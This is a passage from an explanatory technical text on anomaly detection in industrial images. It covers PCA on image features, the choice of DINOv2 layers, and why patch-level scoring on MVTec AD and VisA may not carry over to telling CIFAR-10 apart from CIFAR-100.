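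### Features, local scoring and a narrow class

The features probably made the largest difference. PCA on the pixels of whole MVTec AD images had an average AUROC of 76% in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, while Ndiour and colleagues reached 98.4% with PCA on whole feature grids. Both methods score the entire image, so this gain did not depend on singling out the worst patches. Layer choice also mattered: when Lendering and colleagues used only the last layer of DINOv2 instead of the average of seven middle layers, the AUROC on VisA with four defect-free images fell from 94.1% to 89.3%. They attribute this drop to the loss of local detail in the deepest layers.

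Local scoring can detect a small defect after training on one photograph, but it cannot compensate for wide variation among defect-free objects. With one defect-free training image, SubspaceAD scored 99.2% on VisA's chewing gum but only 80.4% on one of its two macaroni categories, whose defect-free examples differ much more from one another. A subspace for all ten CIFAR-10 classes must cover far more variation than one for a single product photographed by a fixed camera.

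Detecting a scratch is also a different problem from detecting a new class. A scratch creates patches unlike any in the defect-free images, but an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts does not. When a transistor is missing from its board, the patches in its place may show only bare circuit board, which also appears in the defect-free images, so the detector may accept them. It can miss a new class of photograph for the same reason if the class combines familiar parts. The results on industrial defects are therefore weak evidence that patch-level PCA would separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.
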